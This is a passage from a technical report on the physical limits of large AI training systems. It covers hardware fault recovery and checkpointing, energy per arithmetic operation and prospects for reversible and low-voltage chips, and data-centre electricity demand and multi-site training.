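Altenbernd and colleagues found they could prevent most of the harm by watching for sudden changes in the size of parameter updates and repeating any suspicious step. After 10,000 steps, their smallest model had a loss of 3.50 without faults and 3.61 with them. Repeating suspicious steps brought the loss back to 3.50 and slowed training by about 1 per cent. Without this protection, each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps on average.

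These tests used deliberately high fault rates and models with at most 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers also switched the faults off while repeating a step. A defective GPU might make the same error again, so repeating the step on another GPU would be safer.

### The cost of saving and restarting

To avoid starting again after a failure, training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and other data needed to resume. Frequent saving takes up time, but infrequent saving means repeating more work after each failure. Suppose that saving takes time C, restarting takes time R and failures are an average of μ apart. If the software saves once every interval T, a failure loses half an interval of work on average, and the fraction of time lost is roughly

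C/T + T/(2μ) + R/μ

The first two terms have the smallest total when they are equal. This gives the formula that Young published in 1974 in *A first order approximation to the optimum checkpoint interval*:

T = √(2Cμ)

With this interval, saving checkpoints and repeating lost work together take up a fraction √(2C/μ) of the time. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) shows that the formula still holds approximately when errors take time to detect. The operator must then keep older checkpoints too, because the latest may contain corrupted data.

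Large systems save checkpoints mostly in the background, so training typically pauses for only seconds, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024). The table assumes a 10-second pause and a 10-minute restart, which Salpekar and colleagues measured at nearly 100,000 GPUs. The time between failures comes from the Llama 3 run.

| GPUs | Time between failures | Best interval between saves | Time lost to saving and repeated work | Time lost to restarting |
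|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 8 minutes | 4% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 3 minutes | 10% | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | 1 minute | formula no longer valid | more than the time available |

The total time lost with 16,384 GPUs is just under 10 per cent, in line with Meta's report of more than 90 per cent useful time. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) explains that the formula requires saving and restarting to take much less time than the gap between failures, so it fails at a million GPUs. At that scale, a 10-minute restart would have only about a 4 per cent chance of finishing before the next failure, so training would almost stop.

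Restarts therefore have to be much faster or involve fewer machines. Keeping spare machines ready helps, because finding replacements can take up to five minutes. But Salpekar and colleagues found that reconnecting 16,000 GPUs took 17 seconds and reconnecting 98,000 took about 200 seconds, so spares alone would not solve the problem.

Their solution was to restart only part of the cluster. They divided 98,304 GPUs into 12 groups, each with a complete copy of the model. If a GPU fails, its group restarts while the other 11 continue. With a failure every 18 minutes, restarting everything for 10 minutes leaves only 8 minutes of training, or 44 per cent of the time. With partial restarts, they estimated that all training would stop for 3 minutes. Eleven groups would then work for 7 minutes while the twelfth recovered, and all 12 would work for the remaining 8:

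(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%

In their single full-scale test, the pauses totalled nearly 5 minutes, which would give about 71 per cent. Two software problems caused 90 seconds of this. The researchers had devised fixes but not yet repeated the full-scale test. Smaller tests with 256 GPUs showed no clear loss of model quality from training with groups missing.

Google simulated still larger clusters in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Its method also divides the chips into groups with their own copies of the model, but the groups exchange updates through a central coordinator instead of waiting for one another at every step. The coordinator continues without any group that is late or has failed.

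The simulation assumed that each chip would fail once a year. A cluster of 150,000 chips would then have a failure every 3.5 minutes, almost as often as a million GPUs at the Llama 3 rate. If every failure stopped the whole cluster, 72 per cent of its capacity would go to useful work. This rose to 88 per cent if the cluster continued without the failed part, and to 99 per cent if it used 16 independent groups. With 2.4 million chips and a failure every 13 seconds, the three figures were 18, 40 and 86 per cent.

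The simulation assumed that the cluster could reorganise itself in tens of seconds, far less than the 10 minutes in the table. Google's real training tests used only thousands of chips, but the resulting models performed about as well as ordinarily trained ones. Another method, in *SPARe* (2026), repeats some work so that training can survive the loss of a group. In a simulated cluster of 600,000 GPUs, it cut training time by 40 to 50 per cent compared with other methods. According to *FailBench* (2026), no earlier study had compared such methods on the same cluster across different ways of dividing up the work, so it is unclear which would work best.

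A fleet of a million GPUs would need few spares for its size. At the rate of interruptions in Llama 3's training, it would have about 470 interruptions a day. If each interruption put an eight-GPU server out of use for a day, about 3,800 GPUs, or 0.4 per cent of the total, would be idle at any time. If repairs took a week, the share would rise to about 2.7 per cent.

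## How much energy one operation needs

The energy needed for one arithmetic operation determines how much computing a given supply of electricity can support. It already limits the speed of individual chips. *Joule is FLOP* (2026) looks at programs that multiply large matrices on accelerators such as Nvidia's B200. These programs run into the chip's 1,000-watt power limit, so code that uses less energy also runs faster.

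### Where the energy goes

A chip uses energy to switch transistors and charge the wires between them, and loses some to leakage. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects typical figures. An attojoule (aJ) is 10^-18 joules, a femtojoule (fJ) is 1,000 aJ, and a picojoule (pJ) is 1,000 fJ.

| Cost | Typical energy |
|---|---|
| Leakage from one transistor in the time it takes to switch | about 1 aJ |
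| Switching one logic gate | 100 aJ to 100 fJ |
| One 16-bit floating-point operation | about 150 fJ |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 fJ |
| Reading one bit from external memory | about 5 pJ |
| Sending one bit off the chip | 1 to 10 pJ |

Moving data takes a lot of energy because it requires charging wires. Charging a wire takes an energy of CV², where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, which grows with the wire's length. The capacitance of on-chip wires stayed at about 0.2 femtofarads per micrometre in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. At 0.7 volts, a wire 1 centimetre long takes about 1 picojoule to charge. Smaller transistors need less energy, but a micrometre of wire needs as much as before, and a modern chip contains kilometres of wire. Ho and colleagues think wires now probably use more energy than transistors.

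Reading from external memory takes even more energy, because each bit must travel through long wires inside the memory chip and then between chips. Fetching a 16-bit number at 5 picojoules per bit takes 80 picojoules, enough for more than 500 operations. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) uses higher figures of 0.52 picojoules per operation and 11.68 picojoules per bit read for the H100, Nvidia's previous generation of AI chip. By those figures, fetching a 16-bit number takes as much energy as about 360 operations.

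Chips therefore save energy by using each number many times after fetching it. When a language model writes text for one user, it typically uses each parameter once per token (a word or part of a word), in one multiplication and one addition. By the H100 figures, reading the parameter takes 187 picojoules and the arithmetic takes 1. If the chip serves 256 users at once, it reads the parameter once for 512 operations, which take 266 picojoules.

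Measured totals can be much higher than such estimates. *FCDC* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, used 5.6 joules per token when serving one user on an older Nvidia card, the A40. Reading all the parameters at 5 picojoules per bit accounts for about 0.6 joules of this, and the arithmetic for less than 0.01. The card draws about 70 watts even when idle, which adds 1.6 joules per token. Much of the rest probably goes to control circuits and to moving data inside the chip.

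Leakage is harder to estimate. If each of the H100's 80 billion transistors leaked 10 nanoamperes, a figure Ho and colleagues found in earlier work, the chip would lose 520 watts, about three-quarters of its 700-watt limit. With the leakage reported for one fin transistor design, it would lose about 0.01 watts. Leakage in fast chips falls between these two figures.

### A ceiling for ordinary chips

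Ho and colleagues used the costs of switching and wiring to estimate the highest efficiency that CMOS could ever reach. They left out leakage, which they expected to be negligible in an ideal chip. The energy of one operation is then

E = N Q + N C_L L V²

Here N is the number of transistors that switch, Q is the energy each one uses, C_L is the capacitance of a wire per unit length, and L is the average length of wire charged with each switch.

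Ho and colleagues considered 4-bit numbers, which need the least energy and which some AI systems can use. A simple 4-bit multiplier takes about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at any step, so N could be as low as 30. Real chips need many more transistors to direct the work. The H100 has 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is about ten times as many as a 16-bit multiplier needs. They therefore set the upper end of N at 3,000.

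| Quantity | Range in the model | Present value |
|---|---|---|
| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 (4-bit) | roughly 5,000 (16-bit, H100) |
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | about 4 × 10^-18 J |
| Wire capacitance per micrometre | 0.02 to 0.2 fF | 0.2 fF |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 to 190 nm | about 240 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | about 0.7 V |

They drew values at random from these ranges many times and calculated the efficiency each time. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of a factor of five in either direction. To compare this with the H100, they assumed that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, as it does in a simple multiplier. A 16-bit operation would then take 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, so the limit for 16-bit operations would be 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J. The H100 achieves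 about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J, roughly 1/200 of that limit.

The paper contains two slips. It gives the Landauer limit at 300 kelvin as 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is kT, not kT ln 2. This doesn't affect the result, because the range for the energy per switch comes from other published estimates. The second slip is in the range for wires alone, 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP/J, which matches a calculation with V instead of V². With V², the range would be 2.4 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/J. The central estimate is much less sensitive to this. Taking the middle of every range on a logarithmic scale gives 9 × 10^15 FLOP/J with V² and 4 × 10^15 with V.

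More seriously, some of the ranges extend beyond what physics allows. A 12.5-nanometre wire with a tenth of today's capacitance, charged to 0.1 volts, would hold less than a fifth of an electron's charge. A 0.1-volt supply also leaves little difference between a transistor's on and off currents. If 60 millivolts changes the current tenfold, the on current is at most 46 times the off current. With the very low leakage that Ho and colleagues assumed, the transistor would take about 0.2 microseconds to charge even that wire, which is more than 300 of the H100's clock cycles.

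The middle of the range for switching energy, 1.7 × 10^-19 joules, is also only about 42 kT. At that energy, the fleet of 100,000 chips described earlier would have more than 10 million thermal errors a second. The estimate is therefore best treated as a generous upper bound, especially because it covers only the wires inside the arithmetic unit. At 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J, reading a single bit from external memory at today's 5 picojoules would use as much energy as 23,500 operations. A real system could get close to that efficiency only if memory also used far less energy.

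### The gap that remains

Nvidia has since replaced the H100 with the B200 and B300. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, measured about 7.7 × 10^15 operations a second on the B200 with 4-bit numbers and 3.85 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)* (2026) lists a rated peak of 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second for the B300, which has a power limit of 1,100 watts. The table assumes that each chip draws its full power and scales the ceiling to each precision as Ho and colleagues did.

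| Precision | Chip | FLOP/J | Ceiling, FLOP/J | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | H100, rated | 1.4 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^14 | 207-fold |
| 16-bit | B300, rated | 2.0 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^14 | about 140-fold |
| 8-bit | B200, measured | 3.9 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^15 | about 300-fold |
| 4-bit | B200, measured | 7.7 × 10^12 | 4.7 × 10^15 | about 600-fold |

Comparing the B200's 4-bit figure with the 16-bit ceiling understates the remaining gap, putting it at only 40-fold. The gap looks larger at low precision because halving the number of bits only doubles the speed of these chips, whereas the model assumes that it cuts the energy per operation to a quarter. Moving a number takes energy in proportion to its length, so the model probably underestimates the energy that operations on short numbers need.

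At equal precision, efficiency has improved by only about 45 per cent from the H100 to the B300. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran found a similar gain in training, where the B200 was 32 per cent more energy-efficient than the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Most of the advertised progress comes from using shorter numbers, and that gain is not always fully available. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026) reports that the B300 multiplied 4-bit matrices at only about half its stated peak speed.

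Useful work per joule is lower still. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) ran several image-recognition models on both chips. On ViT-Large, which consists mostly of big matrix multiplications, the B300 drew 95 per cent of its maximum power and processed 5.68 images per joule. At about 1.2 × 10^11 operations per image, that is 7 × 10^11 FLOP/J, about a third of the rated figure. On ConvNeXt-Base, the B300 drew only 36 per cent of its maximum power but processed only 2.9 images per joule, compared with 8.8 on the B200. Zand and colleagues suspect immature software or delays in starting many small calculations, so some of the waste may be easy to remove.

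Closing a 140-fold gap would take about seven doublings. GPU efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years, according to earlier work that Ho and colleagues cite, so closing the gap would take about 19 years at that rate. Improvements in manufacturing alone would take more than 40 years, at the six to seven years per doubling that TSMC's plans imply. IBM's experimental processes have improved at about the same rate as TSMC's. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that IBM's "sub-1 nm" chip is up to 70 per cent more energy-efficient than the "2 nm" chip it announced in 2021.

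### Why Frank sees only a tenfold gap

Michael Frank, who has worked on reversible computing since the 1990s, is much less optimistic about ordinary chips. In *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, Frank and Edwards (2023) estimated that conventional CMOS was only about a factor of ten from its ultimate efficiency. They expected efficiency to double over the industry's roadmap, and perhaps to improve by another factor of four before thermal noise became a problem.

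Frank and Edwards' estimate is for a logic node, which consists of a gate's output, its wire and the other gates it drives. Charging the whole node takes 30 to 40 times as much energy as charging the transistors alone. They expected a node to use about 240 attojoules at the end of the roadmap, or 40 if designers could lower the supply voltage to 0.245 volts. On a logarithmic scale, 0.245 volts is also the midpoint of Ho and colleagues' voltage range. At that voltage, though, the middle values of their other ranges give only 0.36 attojoules for a switch and its wire, about 110 times less than the 40 attojoules for a node.

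Most of the disagreement is therefore about capacitance. Frank and Edwards' figures imply roughly 1 femtofarad per node, whereas the model's middle values give each switch about 0.003 femtofarads of wire capacitance. The comparison is imperfect because one node drives several transistors. But Frank and Edwards are more realistic on this point, because imec expects gate spacing to shrink by only about a fifth by 2038, so the wires in ordinary chips are unlikely to become as short as the model's middle value of 49 nanometres.

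Their noise limit is less certain. It concerns the few electrons in a single channel, whose energy can fluctuate briefly. The voltage on a whole 1-femtofarad node fluctuates by only about 2 millivolts at room temperature, which is small even compared with a 0.245-volt supply. Slow switching and variation between transistors would probably cause problems before noise does.

Frank and Edwards also leave out improvements in how chips use their transistors. They compare a supercomputer from 1997 with one from 2022, which did about 41,600 times as much work per joule. Better transistors and wires account for a factor of 200, and better design of the whole system for a further factor of 208.

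The two estimates come closer once design is included. A 4-bit operation on the B200 uses about 130 femtojoules, as much as about 270 of Frank and Edwards' logic nodes at their 2022 energy. If designers could reduce the number of nodes to 30 and the energy of each to 40 attojoules, one operation would use 1.2 femtojoules. That is about 8 × 10^14 FLOP/J, roughly 100 times better than the B200 and a sixth of Ho and colleagues' central estimate. Lower energy per node would contribute a factor of 12, and using fewer nodes a factor of 9. Both are ambitious, so a 100-fold improvement is a more plausible upper limit for ordinary 4-bit logic than 600-fold.

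Frank's earlier paper, *Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing*, argued that ordinary logic would reach a plateau by 2025 if progress continued at its historical rate. He expected engineers to reduce the number of electrons in each signal from about 10,000 to perhaps 100, and then abandon conventional transistors to get down to a single electron. Progress slowed, and signals still contain thousands of electrons.

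### Recovering the energy of each signal

The ceiling assumes that a circuit throws away its signal energy at each change. Reversible computing tries to return that energy to the power supply. If a circuit connects a wire suddenly to a fixed voltage, half of CV² becomes heat in the resistance along the path, and the other half follows when the wire discharges. Raising the voltage gradually over a time t keeps the current small, and the loss becomes roughly

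E ≈ (RC/t) CV²

where R is the resistance. If RC is 10 picoseconds, a ramp lasting 1 nanosecond loses about 1 per cent of CV², compared with 50 per cent for a sudden change. Engineers call this adiabatic switching.

Reversible chips must run slowly to save energy. Halving the speed halves the energy lost in each operation, so two slow chips can do the work of one fast chip with half the power. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), this makes AI a promising use for reversible chips, because its calculations divide easily among many processors. Slower chips may also need less cooling, which would allow tighter packing. Leakage limits how much energy slowing down can save, because it drains energy for as long as an operation lasts. Frank and Edwards found that efficiency is highest when leakage accounts for half the total loss.

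By one calculation, adiabatic circuits could be up to about 400 times as efficient as conventional ones at the same voltage, or about 100 times if each used its own best voltage. The largest gains were for chips running slowly on about a hundredth of a watt, so matching the output of a 1,000-watt accelerator would take a very large number of them. The calculation left out tunnelling through the gate insulator and the extra circuits that reversible logic needs.

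Those extra circuits can be substantial. An AND gate discards information about its inputs, so a reversible version has to keep a record of them and later clear that record by running part of the calculation backwards. A circuit that erases a bit without such a record typically loses far more energy than the Landauer limit, because it has to connect wires that are at different voltages. *RENESIS* (2026) describes a tool that converts ordinary circuits to reversible ones and calculates whether the energy recovered is worth the overhead.

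*Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) also reports other losses in simulations of small circuits. The circuits lost energy because transistors stop conducting below their threshold voltage and because some outputs charged unnecessarily. At 3 gigahertz, a simple gate's energy use with the realistic power supply was within 2 per cent of its use with a perfect one.

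Working hardware has saved much less energy than the models predict. Vaire Computing, a London company where Frank now works, tested a chip named Ice River in August 2025. It used around 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same calculation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives improvement factors of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for a simple bank of capacitors, at 500 megahertz. Simulations had predicted a factor of 2.

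Ice River was mainly a test of the resonator, the circuit that passes energy back and forth. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe, in *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*, that the company had kept the logic simple and unoptimised and would focus on it in the second chip. A calculation in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) suggests that a different kind of resonant circuit could recycle 29/30 of its energy in each clock cycle. Vaire's adder would need to cut its losses about twentyfold to match that.

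### Lower voltages and colder circuits

Lowering the voltage saves energy in the wires as well as the switches. Reducing it from 0.7 to 0.05 volts would cut the energy needed to charge a 1-centimetre wire from 1 picojoule to 5 femtojoules. Ordinary transistors can't work well at such low voltages because it takes at least 60 millivolts to change their current tenfold.

*Solid-state transcapacitor* (Mathuriya, Kotlyar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a switch that avoids this minimum because no current flows through it from end to end. A voltage on the gate squeezes a neighbouring layer and changes how much charge that layer holds. In the paper's model, such switches work at about 50 millivolts and use roughly 100 times less energy than transistors, with individual estimates ranging from 19 to 329 times.

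Thermal noise does not rule this out. A 50-millivolt signal would need a capacitance of about 1 femtofarad to reach the 600 kT that reliable voltage-based logic requires, and the proposed materials hold a lot of charge. But the device is at an early stage. The researchers, who work for the company developing it, showed that pressing on a capacitor changes its response in the right way, but they applied the pressure from outside. A working switch would have to produce the pressure with its own gate.

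Superconducting circuits lower the energy further by working at temperatures where kT is small and wires have no resistance to a steady current. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that operates at −269°C and takes an estimated five times the physical minimum energy to flip. Its developers claim a million-fold advantage over today's chips, but this excludes the energy used by the refrigerator. Even an ideal refrigerator would use about 70 joules to remove 1 joule of heat at that temperature, and real ones use several hundred. At 500 joules per joule removed, the advantage falls to 2,000-fold.

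A memory bit is also simpler than a logic gate. In *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation*, Tang, Ray and Crutchfield (2026) simulated superconducting NAND gates, which can be combined to build any logic circuit. The theoretical minimum energy for their version of the gate is 0.347 kT, and their simulated gates typically used 10 to 100 times that. Their slower design used most of its energy erasing information, when the circuit's state dropped from a high energy well into a lower one. A faster design let the state carry its momentum from one well to another, which reduced errors without using more energy. They simulated only single gates, and a large processor would need millions of them, with wiring and memory at the same low temperature.

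### Computing inside memory

If fetching a number takes hundreds of times as much energy as using it, a chip can save energy by doing the calculation in the memory that holds the number. In one common design, each cell of a memory grid stores a parameter as an electrical conductance, and voltages on the rows represent the inputs. The current through each cell is the voltage multiplied by the conductance, and each column's wire adds up the currents from its cells. The grid does all these multiplications and additions at once, without moving the parameters.

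The results come out as continuously varying currents, which converters must turn back into digital numbers. These converters use a lot of energy and limit accuracy. In 2022, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology presented a circuit without conventional converters. According to the VLSI Symposium's *Technical Tip Sheet* (2022), it had 11.6 times the energy efficiency of comparable designs and 6.9 times the throughput. Each extra bit of precision still takes four times the energy, because it halves the noise a circuit can tolerate, and thermal noise falls only with the square root of capacitance.

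The energy savings claimed for such devices depend heavily on what they are compared with. *FCDC* proposes a memory made of ferroelectric capacitors for attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the others. The researchers estimated a GPU's energy use from its arithmetic and memory traffic, then measured it on an A40. The measured energy was 20 to 1,800 times higher than the estimate, mainly because the card draws power regardless of its workload. A new device could therefore appear to use hundreds of times less energy because the GPU it was compared with was nearly idle.

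## Electricity for very large and widely spread systems

Chips do far more work per joule than they did a few years ago, but data centres use more electricity every year because companies have added computing power faster than efficiency has improved. The maximum size of a system now depends partly on how quickly utilities can supply more power, and on whether the system has to draw it all in one place.

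### Present use

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, so this is equivalent to a constant 55 gigawatts (GW) over the year. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts world consumption that year at 28,600 TWh, of which data centres used about 1.7 per cent. That share covers every kind of data centre, including those that run websites and company records.

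Data centres' electricity consumption grew by 17 per cent in 2025, and consumption by AI-focused data centres grew by 50 per cent, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. These figures are estimates, since few companies publish how much electricity they use.

The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. The IEA calculates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But generating video or running an AI agent on a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a text query. If one request in a thousand becomes a task that needs a thousand times the energy, total consumption roughly doubles.

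### The largest sites

*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates the size of individual sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. It ranks them by IT power, the power available to the computing equipment alone. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which the AI company Anthropic uses, was the largest in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

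The order of the top three is uncertain, because about one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. Cooling could also change the order. Epoch AI normally estimates a site's peak demand by multiplying its IT power by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others. By that rule, New Carlisle would need about 1,240 megawatts and Colossus 2 about 1,320. All these figures are capacities, and a site may draw less.

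The record for power at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record for computing capacity, measured in equivalent Nvidia H100s, has doubled every seven months. Together, these trends imply that computing per watt at the leading sites doubles about every two years. That is somewhat faster than the 2.7-year doubling time for GPUs in general, but only a few sites have held the record and the comparison is rough.

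Known plans fall short of the trend in power at the largest site. If the trend continued, that site would have about 3.6 GW of IT power by the second quarter of 2028. The largest project that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2.26 GW by then. A larger project could still appear, because developers have taken some sites from empty land to operation in under two years.

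### A million accelerators

A million accelerators that draw 1 kilowatt each need 1 GW. If the other processors, memory and network equipment add 10 per cent, the IT power is 1.1 GW. Multiplying by Epoch AI's factors of 1.2 and 1.4 gives about 1.3 to 1.5 GW. Running the system continuously at full power for a year (8,760 hours) would take 11 to 13 TWh.

| Accelerators | Power | Electricity per year | Share of world use in 2025 |
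|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.3–1.5 GW | 11–13 TWh | about 0.04% |
| 10 million | 13–15 GW | 110–130 TWh | about 0.4% |
| 100 million | 130–150 GW | 1,100–1,300 TWh | 4–5% |
| 1 billion | 1,300–1,500 GW | 11,000–13,000 TWh | 40–46% |

Companies have therefore already built sites on the scale of the first row. How easily a country could supply one depends on the size of its grid. Epoch AI (2025) found that 30 GW equalled about 5 per cent of average demand in the United States, 2.5 per cent in China and 90 per cent in the United Kingdom. A 1.5 GW system would use a twentieth as much, or about 0.25 per cent of average demand in the United States and 4.5 per cent in the United Kingdom.

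Electricity is a small part of the cost. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. For 1.1 GW, the hardware would cost about $33 billion, or $6.6 billion a year if it lasted five years. At $60 per megawatt-hour, the electricity would cost less than $800 million a year. An owner therefore loses far more by leaving the chips idle for a year than by paying double for power, which helps explain why developers will accept expensive power if they can get it soon.

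### Projections to 2030

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects that data centres will use about 1,000 TWh in 2030, roughly double the present level (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). That is an average of about 114 GW. The IEA had earlier projected 950 TWh, or around 3 per cent of the world's electricity.

The newer figure comes from the Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). This scenario includes policies governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but does not assume that governments will keep all their pledges (Evans, *IEA*, 2026). It describes one possible future, and its result for data centres depends heavily on how much people use AI and how fast companies can build.

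AI accounts for most of the expected growth. In the earlier projection, consumption by AI-focused data centres triples by 2030, while *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) shows consumption by conventional ones growing by 40 per cent. Both can be true only if AI-focused sites used about 170 TWh in 2025 and use about 510 TWh in 2030. They would then account for nearly three-quarters of the total increase. If a million 1-kilowatt accelerators running at full power need 11 to 13 TWh a year, 510 TWh would run about 40 million of them.

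A few very large sites could take much of the additional supply. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that the IEA counts 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW. If developers built all of them and ran them at full power, they would use about 440 TWh a year, or 85 per cent of the projected increase.

The IEA considers much faster growth before 2030 unlikely because of shortages, but sees a possibility of higher demand afterwards, once suppliers have expanded.

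### What slows construction

Kauf lists six bottlenecks: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory, and advanced packaging (the process that joins processors and memory into one unit). The last two limit the number of accelerators no matter how much electricity is available. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that accelerators use, to last until at least the end of 2027.

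Grids are a problem mainly where developers want to build. According to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese news report on the *World Energy Outlook*, planned data centres in some of the main growth markets would need more power than those markets' current peak demand. Many of these projects will never be built, since developers often propose more than they can finance or connect to the grid.

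Projects totalling more than 2,500 GW are waiting for grid connections worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The figure includes solar farms, batteries and other suppliers as well as large consumers such as data centres, so it does not measure unmet demand. Better use of existing lines and more flexible rules could connect up to 1,600 GW in the near term, which suggests regulation causes much of the delay.

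Some American developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by building gas-fired power stations beside their data centres. Kauf puts the total planned at 47 GW, but only about a fifth of the projects have started clearing land or building. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW worldwide by 2030. To be reliable, such a plant needs 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than the data centre's demand, so a 1.5 GW site would need about 2 to 2.5 GW of generators. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 per cent in 2025, and building a plant may be no faster than waiting for the grid.

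Nuclear power is further off. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that conditional deals for power from small reactors have grown from 25 to 45 GW. Most of this capacity depends on reactors that nobody has yet built.

AI training is also difficult for a power station to supply. The chips work in step and pause together to exchange results, so their power demand rises and falls in unison. The IEA reports repeated swings of more than half of a server's rated capacity within a second. If every server in a site with 1.1 GW of IT power swung by half its capacity at once, demand would change by 550 MW, about the output of a medium-sized power station. Batteries can absorb such swings, and data centres might have 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030.

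### Distance and delay

If one location can't supply enough power, a company can divide the work among several. The processors then have to communicate over long distances, and no signal can travel faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum.

| Distance | One-way delay in fibre | Clock cycles at 2 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| 100 metres, within a building | 0.5 microseconds | 1,000 |
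| 160 km, between nearby cities | 0.8 milliseconds | 1.6 million |
| 4,000 km, across a continent | 20 milliseconds | 40 million |
| 20,000 km, halfway round the world | 100 milliseconds | 200 million |

Real cables take longer routes, and their equipment adds delay. Better engineering could shorten the times in the table by at most a third, by sending light through a vacuum or hollow fibre instead of glass.

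The effect on training depends on how often the processors must wait for one another. Suppose a training step takes 10 seconds. If two sites 4,000 kilometres apart exchange results once per step, the delay adds only 0.2 per cent. If engineers split each layer of the model between the sites, a step might need 400 exchanges, one after another, which would add 8 seconds. Companies therefore keep the work that needs the most frequent exchanges inside one building and give each site a complete copy of the model.

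### Bandwidth and rare synchronisation

The amount of data is usually a bigger problem than the delay. After each step of ordinary training, the copies have to combine their gradients. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, every site has to send 16 trillion bits. If the sites exchange data after every H steps, and the processors do nothing while they wait, the share of time that goes to useful work is

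Ht / (Ht + D/B + L)

Here t is the time per step, D is the amount of data, B is the speed of the link in bits per second and L is the delay. With 10-second steps, and a delay too short to matter, the formula gives:

| Link speed | Exchange every step | Every 100 steps | Every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 0.6% | 38% | 76% |
| 100 gigabits per second | 6% | 86% | 97% |
| 1 terabit per second | 38% | 98% | over 99% |
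| 10 terabits per second | 86% | over 99% | over 99% |

A company can therefore either pay for very fast links or exchange data less often. It can also send results while the next calculations are running, so that processors spend less time waiting.

Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, trains one model across several sites that rarely exchange data. Each site starts with the same parameters and trains its own copy on different data, typically for hundreds of steps, then calculates how much each parameter has changed. The sites average these changes, apply the average to the shared starting parameters, and repeat the process from there. In the original tests, eight groups that exchanged data every 500 steps produced a model about as good as one trained in the usual way.

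The copies may drift so far apart between exchanges that their average is worse than any single well-trained copy would be. The drift grows with the number of groups and the time between exchanges. The share of time the chips spend working doesn't measure this drift, so a spread-out run can keep its chips busy while the model learns less from the same amount of computation.

Communication uses a small share of the energy when the sites are large. Even if sending a bit between cities took 1 microjoule, at least 100,000 times as much as sending it off a chip, 16 trillion bits would take 16 megajoules, while a 1.4 GW system uses 14,000 megajoules in one 10-second step.

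### Training runs across several sites

Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model in 2023 on chips in several data centres, keeping the chips synchronised at every step. Google reported that 97 per cent of the time in its largest job went to completing new steps. That figure accounts for time lost to failures and restarts, but not for time spent waiting within a step, so it doesn't measure how much the distance between data centres slowed training.

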